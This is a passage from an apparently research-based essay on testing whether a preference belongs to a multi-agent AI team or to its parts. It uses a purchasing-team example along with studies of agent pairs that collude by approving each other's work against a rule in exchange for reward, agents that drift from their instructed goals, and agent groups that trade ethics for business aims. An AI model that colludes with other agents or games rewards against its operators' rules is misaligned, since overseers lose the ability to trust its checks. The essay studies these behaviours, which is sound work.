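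With the new models, one supplier still gets 80% of the orders in every run and the other four get 5% each. Each supplier wins equally often, so A's average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20% hides this pattern. A team that trusts its own notes apparently settles on one supplier, and the old models make that supplier A. Similarly, the agents in Ashery and colleagues' naming game always settled on a letter, and their biases influenced which one.

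The old models choose evenly at first but still end up with A. Their bias might be too slight to show in ten orders, or it might affect what they write rather than what they buy, so that they describe A's deliveries more warmly than anyone else's. The company can test this by having one model write the notes and another choose. If A's share recovers when an old model writes and a new one chooses, but not when the roles are reversed, the bias is in the writing.

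Regrowth of this kind resembles self-repair, which needs its own test. Whether or not it is self-repair, the company has to both replace the models and clear the notes. Replacing only the models leaves the goal in the notes, and the existing models will refill the notes if the company only clears them.

### Two parts that are each enough

Now suppose a different team, in which no single swap has any effect:

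| | Old routing | Shuffled routing |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral prompts | 90% | 20% |

The prompts contain a sample order to A, and the router puts A at the top of the list. Either alone is enough to send nine orders in ten to A, so someone who swapped only one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

The interaction measures how far the effect of one swap depends on the other. It is the result with both parts replaced, minus the two results with one part replaced, plus the result with neither:

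20 − 90 − 90 + 90 = −70

Replacing the prompts changes nothing while the old routing is in place, but removes 70 points once the routing has also been replaced. Crediting each part with 35 points would be misleading, because replacing either one never changes the score by 35 points.

An interaction of the opposite sign means that the preference depends on both parts. In the earlier case of the alphabetical router and the workers that take the first name, the rate is 90% with neither part changed, and 20% after shuffling the list, replacing the model, or doing both. The interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 90 = +70. Either swap alone removes the preference.

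Testing every combination takes many runs. Four parts with two versions each make 16 teams, and 30 runs of 50 orders per team come to 24,000 orders. A search that stopped at pairs would miss redundancy among three parts. Starting with the team built entirely from replacements, which gives A 20%, and putting the old parts back one at a time takes fewer runs. This shows which parts are enough to produce the preference, whereas taking parts out shows which ones it needs. In the redundant team, restoring either the old prompts or the old routing alone brings back 90%.

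When two redundant parts favour the same supplier, it may be coincidence, or they may have a common cause. For example, a script might build both the sample order and the router's list every night from one supplier file in which A comes first. Replacing the prompts and the routing would then work only until the next morning. The company can check by moving E to the top of the file. If both parts favour E the next day, the file is the common cause, and the company should fix the problem there. If the common cause lies in the past, such as training data that two models share, the company can't change it and has to deal with each model separately.

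Whether parts look redundant can depend on when they are tested. In the team whose preference grew back, the notes alone seemed responsible during the first ten orders. In orders 41 to 50, replacing the models gave 86%, clearing the notes gave 80%, and doing both gave 20%, an interaction of 20 − 86 − 80 + 90 = −56.

### Replacing one of two colluding agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a swap test much like this on real pairs of agents. The two agents check each other's work over many rounds. A rule forbids them to approve work without complete evidence, but the channel between them is too narrow to carry that evidence. A reward usually favours approval. New agents follow the rule and reject the work. After some rewarded rounds, many pairs start approving each other's work anyway, which Cahyono calls collusion.

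Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had approved in two rounds, then resumed it under different changes. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. Replacing an agent meant wiping its memory, so that a new agent of the same model took its place. Both agents approved in these shares of the next five rounds:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
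|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| None, reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The DeepSeek pairs are a real case of redundancy. Stopping the reward leaves collusion at 100%, replacing both agents leaves it at 79%, and doing both ends it, so the interaction is 0 − 100 − 79 + 100 = −79. For the other two models the interaction is only −12 and −19, because wiped agents took much longer to start colluding again. Collusion in those models depended mainly on memory, which the reward could slowly rebuild.

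Replacing one agent shows why it is useful to measure the members as well as the group. With the reward stopped, no pair colluded, but the agent that kept its memory still approved work against the rule in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions, while the newcomer never did. Measuring only collusion between the pair would have missed this remaining behaviour.

While the reward continued, that member made the collusion return faster. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs in which both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. It also formed again in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran a different model.

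Clearing part of the agents' memory rarely stopped collusion. Cahyono removed the past conversation, the private reflections or the reasons given for each decision, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and memory part. It fell to 0% only for GPT-6-Luna without its past conversation; the same removal left Gemini at 45% and DeepSeek at 100%. The part of memory that sustains collusion therefore varies with the model, even within one game.

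GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of rounds after reading a notice that the reward had ended. However, their system prompts (the standing instructions that come before everything else) still contained an instruction to maximise reward, which could have caused the collusion. When Cahyono removed that instruction as well, the pairs colluded in 59% of rounds.

The study is a single-author preprint limited to one game and to pairs of agents that began colluding within ten rewarded rounds. The two agents in each pair were equals with no manager, and each kept its full transcript, whereas most teams share summaries or files.

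### A new model that inherits an old history

More evidence on swaps comes from research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the experiment that later work relies on. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt that tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The available shares force it to choose between the two. Emails and news articles pressure it to pursue the other goal but never order it to switch.

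Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run free of such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into goal-aligned shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, using 20 random seeds that determined which messages arrived. Every model drifted to some degree. In another version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal as a temporary step. The longer that step lasted, the worse agents generally were at returning to their own goal.

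To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the history of the temporary phase. Filler text of equal length caused little drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main reason. A history in which the agent had answered every message with random strings caused more drift. This suggests that models continue whatever pattern is in their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. They also had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did with its own history and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the models remained.

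Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, turned the exchange of histories into their main test, using newer models and 10 seeds in the fund. They measured drift at each step from the money invested in shares that fit the goal and shares that don't:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (fitting − not fitting) / total budget

A score of 0 means that everything is in fitting shares, and a score of 1 means that everything is in other shares. On their own, all the newer models stayed at or very near 0 for 30 steps under pressure, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

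In the takeover design, GPT-4o-mini manages the fund for 30 steps with the goal of maximising profits and drifts towards low emissions. A newer model then takes over for 10 steps, with the same system prompt and GPT-4o-mini's history as its own. The results differed by model:

- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profits.
- The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which work through a problem before answering, usually identified the right goal but pursued it incompletely.
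- Models without such reasoning typically took over some of the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved still further from the goal after the takeover.

In the reversal design, the same model runs throughout. It maximises profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers edit the original system prompt to demand the lowest emissions, without changing the history or telling the model about the edit. Menon and colleagues counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal over the next 10 steps was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted it, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept maximising profits.

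The history overrode the prompt in both designs for Qwen3-235B, but in neither for GPT-5.1. How much the history matters therefore depends on the model that continues it, so such a test can't show that the history holds the goal in general. It also depends on the task. In a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room and each experiment had 5 seeds, only Qwen3-235B kept noticeable drift after a takeover under pressure.

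Two details limit what one can infer. Every takeover under pressure in the fund continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the seeds varied only what happened afterwards. The score also counts shares that an agent already owns. In a harder version of the takeover, many models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the green ones they had inherited, which raises the score even though their new decisions fit the goal. For the purchasing team, counting only new orders would be better.

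These experiments also tested single agents in succession, not collectives, and used models from 2025 or earlier. In the takeover design, a new model receives the old history as a record of its own actions. A worker that reads notes written by others might give them less or more weight, but neither study tested this.

### Changing the manager and the lines of communication

Few studies swap parts of a group and measure what the group pursues rather than how well it performs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents that wrote business proposals or built software, in tasks that each set a business aim against an ethical one. Groups using Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, achieved more of the business aim and less of the ethical one than the same model working alone.

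Shen and colleagues then varied the model too, comparing a single agent with a group under both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in a two-by-two design. On a scale from 0 to 1, using a group lowered the ethics score for the consulting proposals by 0.483 under Opus 4.1 but by only 0.045 under Opus 4.5, an interaction of 0.438. Replacing either the older model or the group removed most of the problem. When the task was to build a news recommender, the interaction was zero. The newer model raised the score by 0.213 for both single agents and groups, and using a group lowered it by 0.142 under both models. Whether the effects of the model and the group interact can therefore depend on the task.

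Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents, arranged as hierarchies, hubs, flat groups or at random, with different roles and connections. None of this strongly affected the gap between groups and single agents. But the larger the share of members whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics, the lower the ethics score and the higher the business score.

Individual members, however, could be easy to do without. When some agents refused to contribute to a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves. Replacing a willing member with an objector might therefore leave the group's output unchanged.

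Srinivasan and colleagues also varied how the agents communicated, keeping the model fixed and measuring how each team balanced safety against cost or audience. Neither a group chat nor any of three ways of arranging reviews reliably restored the single agent's balance. Their recommender task gives a further reason not to generalise from one swap. Mythos Preview's teams fell furthest behind the single agent in the hospital task but had the smallest gap in the recommender task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

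*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as the manager of one fixed pool of member models. Average scores across eight tasks ranged from about 25 to 50 out of 100, depending on the manager. These scores measure accuracy, speed, cost and the quality of the coordination, but not what the groups were trying to achieve. A search found no studies that swap only the managing model and measure the group's goals. This gap matters because most people would suspect the manager first as the source of those goals.

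Measuring only performance can completely hide the effect of a swap. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. In a code review, every group in every condition found at least one of three planted errors, so this measure could not show any difference between the arrangements. In a separate discussion task, an index built from counts of certain words and of private remarks differed by nearly one standard deviation between groups with hidden coordinators and groups with visible leaders, though what the index means is open to doubt.

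The purchasing team has a milder form of this problem. When the team chooses A 90% of the time, a swap could weaken the preference a lot without changing that figure. The company can make the measure more sensitive by raising A's price. If both teams choose A nine times in ten at equal prices, but the old team will pay up to 4% extra to stay with A and the team with new models only 1%, the old models were contributing to the preference.

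### Survival that misleads

Suppose the company replaces each part in turn and the team still buys from A every time. This doesn't show that the preference belongs to the team as a whole, because redundancy or shared training could also explain it. More than one part may be able to produce the preference on its own, so that replacing any one of them changes nothing. Or the new model, even if it comes from a different maker, may have learned from much the same text as the old one and favour A for the same reason. To test for shared training, the company has to run the new model alone, with shuffled lists and no notes, and see what it buys.

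The same goal may also appear in more than one prompt. An engineer who rewrites the workers' instructions can easily forget that the planner's prompt specifies "our usual supplier". In production systems, prompts also sit in tool descriptions and template files, so it is safest to search everything that reaches a model for A's name before the test begins.

Finally, the task itself may reward one behaviour. If A delivers faster, any competent team will end up buying from A, and the preference will survive every swap because the team will relearn it from experience. Testing a team built entirely from new parts shows whether this is happening. Cahyono ran into this problem twice. New pairs of DeepSeek agents colluded within four rewarded rounds in every run, which left no room for a remaining colluder to speed up collusion. Cahyono also had to abandon two pilot experiments in simulated markets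 because new agents didn't start by competing, so persistence couldn't be distinguished from what they would have done anyway.

Even genuine persistence in the group can have different explanations. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a population may settle on generous contributions to a common fund because its members imitate each other, because they share expectations, or because each hopes for better treatment in return. In the purchasing team, workers might copy the last order, expect the planner to want A, or buy from A because the planner checks other orders more closely. If the planner began checking all orders equally closely, only the last reason would disappear, so changing the checks is another useful swap.

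### Disappearance that misleads

A swap can also end the preference by leaving the team unable to do its job. In Shen and colleagues' consulting groups, GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and the groups did worse than a single agent. If the company installs a worker model with the same weakness, orders may fail or go to whichever supplier's form accepts them. A's share would then fall towards 20%, as it would if the company replaced the workers with a random choice of supplier. The company should therefore measure competence separately, for example by the share of orders that arrive complete and at the lowest price. A fall in A's share is evidence about the preference only if those figures hold steady.

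Or the team may have changed its goal for a good reason. A new worker model might find that E discounts large orders and record this in the notes, after which the planner starts combining orders and sending them to E. The team did prefer A, but gave up that preference to get the lowest price. The change therefore doesn't prove that the preference belonged to the old model, just as a firm may have had a strategy even if a new director persuaded the board to drop it.

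If the log shows that the change followed the team's usual way of making decisions, with a reason in the notes and a decision by the planner, it looks like a revision. If A's share collapsed on the first order, before any member could have read or written anything, the swap itself removed something the preference needed. The company can also test whether the reason in the notes explains the change by withdrawing E's discount and seeing whether the orders return to A.

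When a model in the reversal design switched to low emissions, it was obeying its operator's new instruction. The switch shows that the new prompt overrode the profit goal, as one would want with such an agent, but the agent may still have been pursuing profit before.

### How much can be replaced before it is another team

If the company replaces the models, prompts, routing and notes all at once and the preference disappears, it learns nothing about whether the old team had the preference, because almost nothing of that team remains. At some point between changing one prompt and replacing everything, the result is no longer about the same team.

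The puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces its planks one by one suggests that the order of replacement matters more than the amount. Suppose the company replaces one worker, lets the newcomer work alongside the others for a month, replaces the next, and continues until it has replaced them all. Like a team built from scratch, the final team has none of the original workers, but there was never a day when the old team stopped and a new one started. People treat firms and football clubs as continuing through gradual replacement, and it seems reasonable to treat an AI collective the same way.

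Gradual replacement also makes a stronger test. If the preference for A survives a complete turnover of this kind, and a team built from scratch doesn't develop it, then the preference didn't depend on any original part, and the task didn't create it. It must have been passed on, most likely through the way the members work with one another and with their notes. Cahyono replaced either one agent or both at once. The obvious next step would be to replace one, wait for the collusion to form again, and then replace the other. If the pair still colluded more than a new pair would, the collusion would have persisted without either original agent.

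Which parts must persist for a team to remain the same team is partly a matter of choice. In *Relic* (2026), a study of organisations of agents, replacing a member erases its private memory, workspace, commitments and experience, but a new member takes over its role and the shared work can persist. On this approach, the organisation consists of its roles and shared work, and its members can change. The argument from firms supports the same view. A purchasing team that replaced its models but kept its roles, routing and notes would then be the same team, whereas giving the same models new roles, routing and notes would create a new one.

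Someone who cares mainly about the models, perhaps because they might have interests of their own, could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. But the company needs to name, before the test, the parts whose replacement would make a new team. Otherwise it could choose its definition to suit the result. It would be tempted to say that the team is the same and the preference is the team's if the preference survives, and that the team is new and the old one is still under suspicion if it doesn't.

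Ships and firms are rarely copied, but every swap test in this design copies the team from a saved state, so by the end there may be hundreds of teams with equal claims to be the original. They can't all be the original, since they differ from one another. This doesn't interfere with finding out which parts control the preference, because the comparison requires only that the copies start alike. It matters more for ownership. If one copy later overcharges a customer, it would be odd to hold the others accountable, because they share its past but didn't place that order.

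## Modelling the whole group as a single agent

Swap tests can find the parts that keep the purchasing team buying from supplier A, but they don't settle whether the team as a whole is pursuing anything. One approach to that question is to describe the team twice, once with all its parts and once as a single agent with a single goal. If the single-agent description correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the prices, the suppliers or the instructions, there is a good case for treating the team as an agent. The comparison requires a definition of an agent that applies to both the parts and the whole team.

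### Adapting to different consequences

The causal account of having a goal comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

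To turn this definition into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues separate what happens on one occasion from the rule behind it. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which can take new values on every run. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how its value is determined. These are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

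If someone secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse still goes right. If the cheese is on the left in 90% of runs from then on, and the mouse has time to learn this, its decision rule should change. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice has then responded to a change in the mechanism that places the cheese. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by looking for this kind of response.

The company can do the same by permanently crossing the order forms for A and B, as in the earlier experiment, so that each form brings the other supplier's parts. The router still lists the suppliers alphabetically, so it isn't an agent. But the engineer who wrote it might have written something else had she known about the crossed forms, so the router and its author together do adapt. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because designers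 who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat.

To test one worker, the company has to hold the planner, the router and the notes fixed and change only which parts the worker's orders bring. A worker that keeps its own history and reads the delivery slips may start ordering from "B" to get A's parts. A worker whose context is cleared after every order can't learn that the forms are crossed and will keep ordering from "A". A team of such workers may still adapt, because one worker can note that an order to "A" brought B's parts, and the next can read the note and order from "B". The team then passes the test, even though each worker fails it when the notes are held fixed.

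A team that follows A through the crossed forms may want A itself, or may value A only for delivering on time. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting off the later consequences. The company makes every supplier equally punctual, lets the team learn this, and then crosses the forms. If the team still follows A, it wants A itself. If it stops, it wanted punctuality or something else that A used to bring, or it may have wanted only the lowest price all along. A team that cares only about price could buy from A for years, because Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always breaks ties between equally good options in the same way.

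Kenton and colleagues' procedure is less reliable at counting agents. They acknowledge that it wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent in a game where a human and a robot share one utility (a number that measures how good the outcome is). The procedure might also count a purchasing team as one agent if all its members sought the lowest price, however badly they worked together.

### When one agent can stand in for many

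In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) set out conditions under which a model with one agent can replace a model with several. They count a group as a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They don't claim that this is all there is to agency.

Their definition of an agent starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a standard of rationality. They mainly use best response. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give a higher expected utility, given the other mechanisms. Something is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are.

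By this definition alone, everything is an agent, because if every outcome has the same utility, every policy is a best response, including the router's. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must also respond differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The router always sorts a given list in the same way, so it is at most a trivial agent.

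Three translations connect the detailed model to the simple one:

- The variable alignment matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model, and never uses a detailed variable twice. "The team's purchases" might stand for the choices of all three workers.
- The value mapping, τ, translates values. If two workers order from A and one from E, the team's purchases are two-thirds from A.
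- The intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to mechanisms. If A's price goes up by 5% in the supplier file, A costs 5% more in the simple model.

Let *M* be the detailed model and *M*′ the simple one, with ordinary variables *V* and *V*′. Let *y* be any change that ω can translate, and let S stand for the states in which the mechanisms can settle after a change. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every such *y*,

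P[S(*M*; *y*)](τ(*V*)) = P[S(*M*′; ω(*y*))](*V*′)

One can change the detailed system, let it settle and translate the outcome into the simple model's terms, or translate the change first, make it in the simple model and let that settle. Both routes must give the same probabilities, including when nothing is changed. In a strong abstraction, every possible change to the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to some change in the detailed system.

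Suppose we model a purchasing team as a single agent that seeks the lowest price and chooses supplier A when prices are equal. The log of past orders fits this model, but it fits equally well with workers who take the first name on the list, which is A. If A's price goes up by 5%, the model predicts that A will stop getting orders. If the workers are taking the first name, A will keep all its orders and the prediction will be wrong.

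Jørgensen and colleagues place few restrictions on the mapping ω because they think the right ones depend on the application. They even allow ω to leave some changes untranslated. An engineer could therefore make the test easy to pass by leaving out awkward changes, such as reversing the router's list, so she should decide which changes to include before seeing the results.

Members who share a goal don't automatically form one agent. To adapt an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, suppose two workers both want the team to save as much as possible. The team saves 1 if both order from A, 2 if both order from E, and nothing if they split. When both order from A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both orders would choose E. The two-worker model can settle on either A or E, while the single-agent model can settle only on E, so the single-agent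 model doesn't fit. If each worker instead assumed that the other would respond sensibly, both would choose E and the single-agent model would fit. Whether a group acts as one agent therefore depends partly on how its members reason about each other.

### An actor and a critic

A group can also pursue something that none of its members is trying to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, one common design combines an actor with a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility rises as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward. The actor chooses an action, and its utility is the critic's prediction for that action, so neither of them maximises the reward itself.

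Suppose the first of two actions brings a reward 30% of the time and the second 70%. The critic predicts 0.3 and 0.7, and the actor picks the second action. If someone then swaps the actions' effects, the critic revises its predictions to 0.7 and 0.3, the actor picks the first action, and the pair still gets a reward 70% of the time. If the critic is prevented from revising its predictions after the swap, the actor keeps picking the second action and gets a reward only 30% of the time. The pair adapts to what its actions bring, which the actor doesn't do on its own.

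Kenton and colleagues describe the actor and critic as two agents, but also draw a coarser diagram with only one agent. They warn against treating the critic as the only agent, because an analyst who did so would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument for the coarser diagram by proving that it is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model and that the utility of its single agent is the reward.

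Their proof uses a critic that predicts correctly for both actions, although the critic is rewarded for accuracy, as defined here, only on the action taken. Suppose, in the original setting, that the critic wrongly predicts 0 for the second action. The actor keeps choosing the first, and the critic's prediction of 0.3 for that action is right on average, so neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to change. A single agent that maximised the reward would choose the second action. The purchasing team could get stuck in the same way if someone records in the notes that E is unreliable and nobody orders from E again.

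### When no member adapts

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a collective agent. Their Proposition 16 begins with a simple model that is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and picks out one variable in it, such as the team's purchases. That variable can't belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. Each detailed mechanism behind it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.
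2. The simple model never merges different values of the variable's direct causes. In mathematical terms, the mapping of those values is injective.

If every member follows a fixed rule, the group can't be an agent that adapts its policy. Such members respond to any given input in the same way, whatever changes elsewhere. The second condition implies that the group does too, and the consistency equation implies the same of the simple model.

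The second condition is needed because a simple model can make fixed rules look adaptive. Suppose the workers always buy from the cheapest supplier, and the simple model records only that a price list arrived, not the prices on it. While A is usually the cheapest, the team usually responds to a list by buying from A, and when E becomes the cheapest, it buys from E instead. The team seems to have changed its policy, although the workers still follow the same rule.

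Whether Proposition 16 rules out collective agency in most groups of language models depends on what counts as a member's rule. Operators rarely retrain the models while they work, so if everything a model reads counts as input, its rule for turning text into text is fixed and meets the first condition. If the notes help to set the rule, the workers' rules change whenever someone adds a line. Kenton and colleagues take the second approach to a program that repeatedly chooses among options, treating its earlier choices and their results as part of the mechanism behind its later ones. This approach seems better for the purchasing team too, because the company wants to know how buying settles down after a month of crossed forms. But the proposition then has little bearing on teams that learn from their notes.

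It could be more useful for debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate fails if the opponents secretly pursue a common aim, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help show that they don't. The reliability of any such assurance would depend on how accurately the debaters are modelled.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Few real groups will satisfy the consistency equation exactly. As a proof of concept for approximate cases, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on its own pollution level, *q*. Citizens benefit from their country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total, *Q*. A citizen's utility is

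*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, using *A*, *B* and *D* in place of the personal numbers. Such a country chooses

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

The researchers lowered the citizens' liking for pollution, *a*, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to work out each country's *A*/*B*, then predicted the pollution levels for 500 new changes. Their baseline predicted that pollution would stay the same after each change.

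| How each country decides | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG): payments make honest answers worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

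Under VCG the single-agent model is exact in theory, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility. The remaining error comes from the network's estimates.

The good result for median voting is weaker evidence of collective agency than it looks. Solving the formula above for *A*/*B* gives

*A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*)

For any five pollution levels, some values of *A*/*B* reproduce them exactly. The network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens, so it could in principle fit any voting method whose results depend on those changes in a regular way. It could even fit a country that polluted more whenever its citizens liked pollution less. It couldn't fit the random dictators, because the same changes led to different results from one draw to the next.

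The simulation therefore mainly separates predictable voting methods from unpredictable ones. A stricter test would keep one country's citizens the same, so that its *A*/*B* should stay fixed, and change only those of other countries. The formula then predicts exactly how the country should respond to the new world total. Jørgensen and colleagues used such changes to estimate *D*/*B* for VCG and median voting. An equivalent test for the purchasing team would keep the team the same, change the suppliers' prices and predict the team's next orders.

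### A group and its ruler

The poor fit for random dictators comes from the random draw rather than from dictatorship. Jørgensen and colleagues did not simulate a country with one permanent dictator, but their formulas imply that the single-agent model would fit it perfectly. The dictator would choose the pollution level that maximised her own utility, which already has the form that the model assumes for a country, so her *a*, *b* and *d* would serve as the country's *A*, *B* and *D*. A good fit therefore can't distinguish a collective with a goal of its own from a group that carries out its ruler's goal.

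The two can be told apart by checking whose preferences move the group's utility. Imagine two countries, each with 100 identical citizens who have *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. One uses VCG, so its *A*/*B* is 50/10 = 5. The other has a permanent dictator, so its *A*/*B* is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The countries behave alike until someone changes the citizens one at a time:

| Whose liking for pollution falls by 0.1 | *A*/*B* under VCG | *A*/*B* under the dictator |
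|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 5 | 5 |
| Everybody's | 4 | 4 |
| The dictator's, or one citizen's under VCG | 4.99 | 4 |
| One other citizen's | 4.99 | 5 |

Making small changes to what one person wants at a time can mislead, however. Under median voting, a slight change usually matters only if it affects the person who casts the middle vote, so that person looks like a dictator. Larger changes, or changes to several people at once, can give someone else the middle vote, whereas a real dictator stays decisive whatever the others want.

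To apply this to the purchasing team, the company first measures how much extra the team will pay to stay with A, say 4%. It then adds a mild preference for E to one member's prompt at a time. If the premium drops to 1% when the planner has the added preference but stays at 4% when any worker has it, the planner controls the team's choice. If the premium drops to 3% whichever member has it, the members share control. The company should repeat the test with stronger preferences and with several members at once, in case the decisive member changes.

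The ruler may also be outside the team. If the planner's preference follows the wishes of the company's purchasing manager, the planner is only passing them on, and the test has to include the manager. A model that leaves out the ruler will place the decision somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint counts as a decision aimed at accuracy. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision instead. Similarly, a model of the purchasing team that omits the planner may attribute the planner's decisions to the workers.

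### Whether a group's goal can be a cause

Even if the company finds no ruler and the single-agent model predicts the team's orders, someone may doubt that the team's preference causes them. Each order already seems to have a complete cause in the members, such as a line in the notes and the text that one worker wrote after reading it, so the team's preference seems to contribute nothing. The same problem arises for the mind, where neurons seem to cause an arm to move without any contribution from the intention to move it. The problem rests on the principle, stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause.

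The philosopher Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, it is too specific to say that the target being scarlet caused the peck, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

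Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Similarly, suppose the team would still have bought from A if its preference had rested on another worker's notes. The preference is then a better candidate for the cause than the particular notes.

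List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define a cause as something that makes a difference. In all relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the cause is present and does not occur when it is absent. Their example is a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. Taking "at least 150 mg" meets both conditions for causing recovery. Taking "more than 50 mg" fails the first, because 100 mg doesn't cure anyone, and taking "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg also works.

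On this account, we find out whether a group's goal is a cause by experiment rather than by logic. If the effect doesn't depend on how the members realise the goal, only the goal makes the difference, so the details are not causes. If the effect does depend on those details, both they and the goal can be causes. The consistency equation requires a similar independence from detail. When ω translates two detailed changes into the same change in the simple model, both must lead to the same result in that model. But a purchasing team ruled by its planner also passes, because the planner's preference and the team's preference are always present or absent together, and so each makes the same difference to the orders.

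Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to this account and builds an alternative on Yablo's earlier work. The result casts doubt on List and Menzies' main conclusion, that the exclusion principle is false when causes are difference-makers. Others may reject difference-making from the start. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball produces another's motion, can accept every result about differences and still insist that only the members produce any orders. Difference-making seems more useful to a company deciding what to change, because the company needs to know what the orders depend on, but it doesn't settle who owns the goal.

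Yablo warns against demanding too much of a cause. His principle compares only candidates that stand in a part-whole relation, in the broad sense in which being red is part of being scarlet. If a cause had to screen off every rival of any kind, the candidates would usually rule one another out. Treating each comparison as a coin toss, which he admits is crude, he calculates that no candidate survives 56% of the time with two candidates and 98% of the time with five. The purchasing team has at least seven places where the preference might be, so a test that required one of them to screen off all the others could easily find none that did.

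### From simulated voters to language models

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to groups of language models, including groups that coordinate through shared memory, but their evidence comes from proofs and simulated voters. Kenton and colleagues analysed diagrams of systems rather than experimenting on running ones. Neither work shows whether a single-agent model would predict how a real purchasing team behaves.

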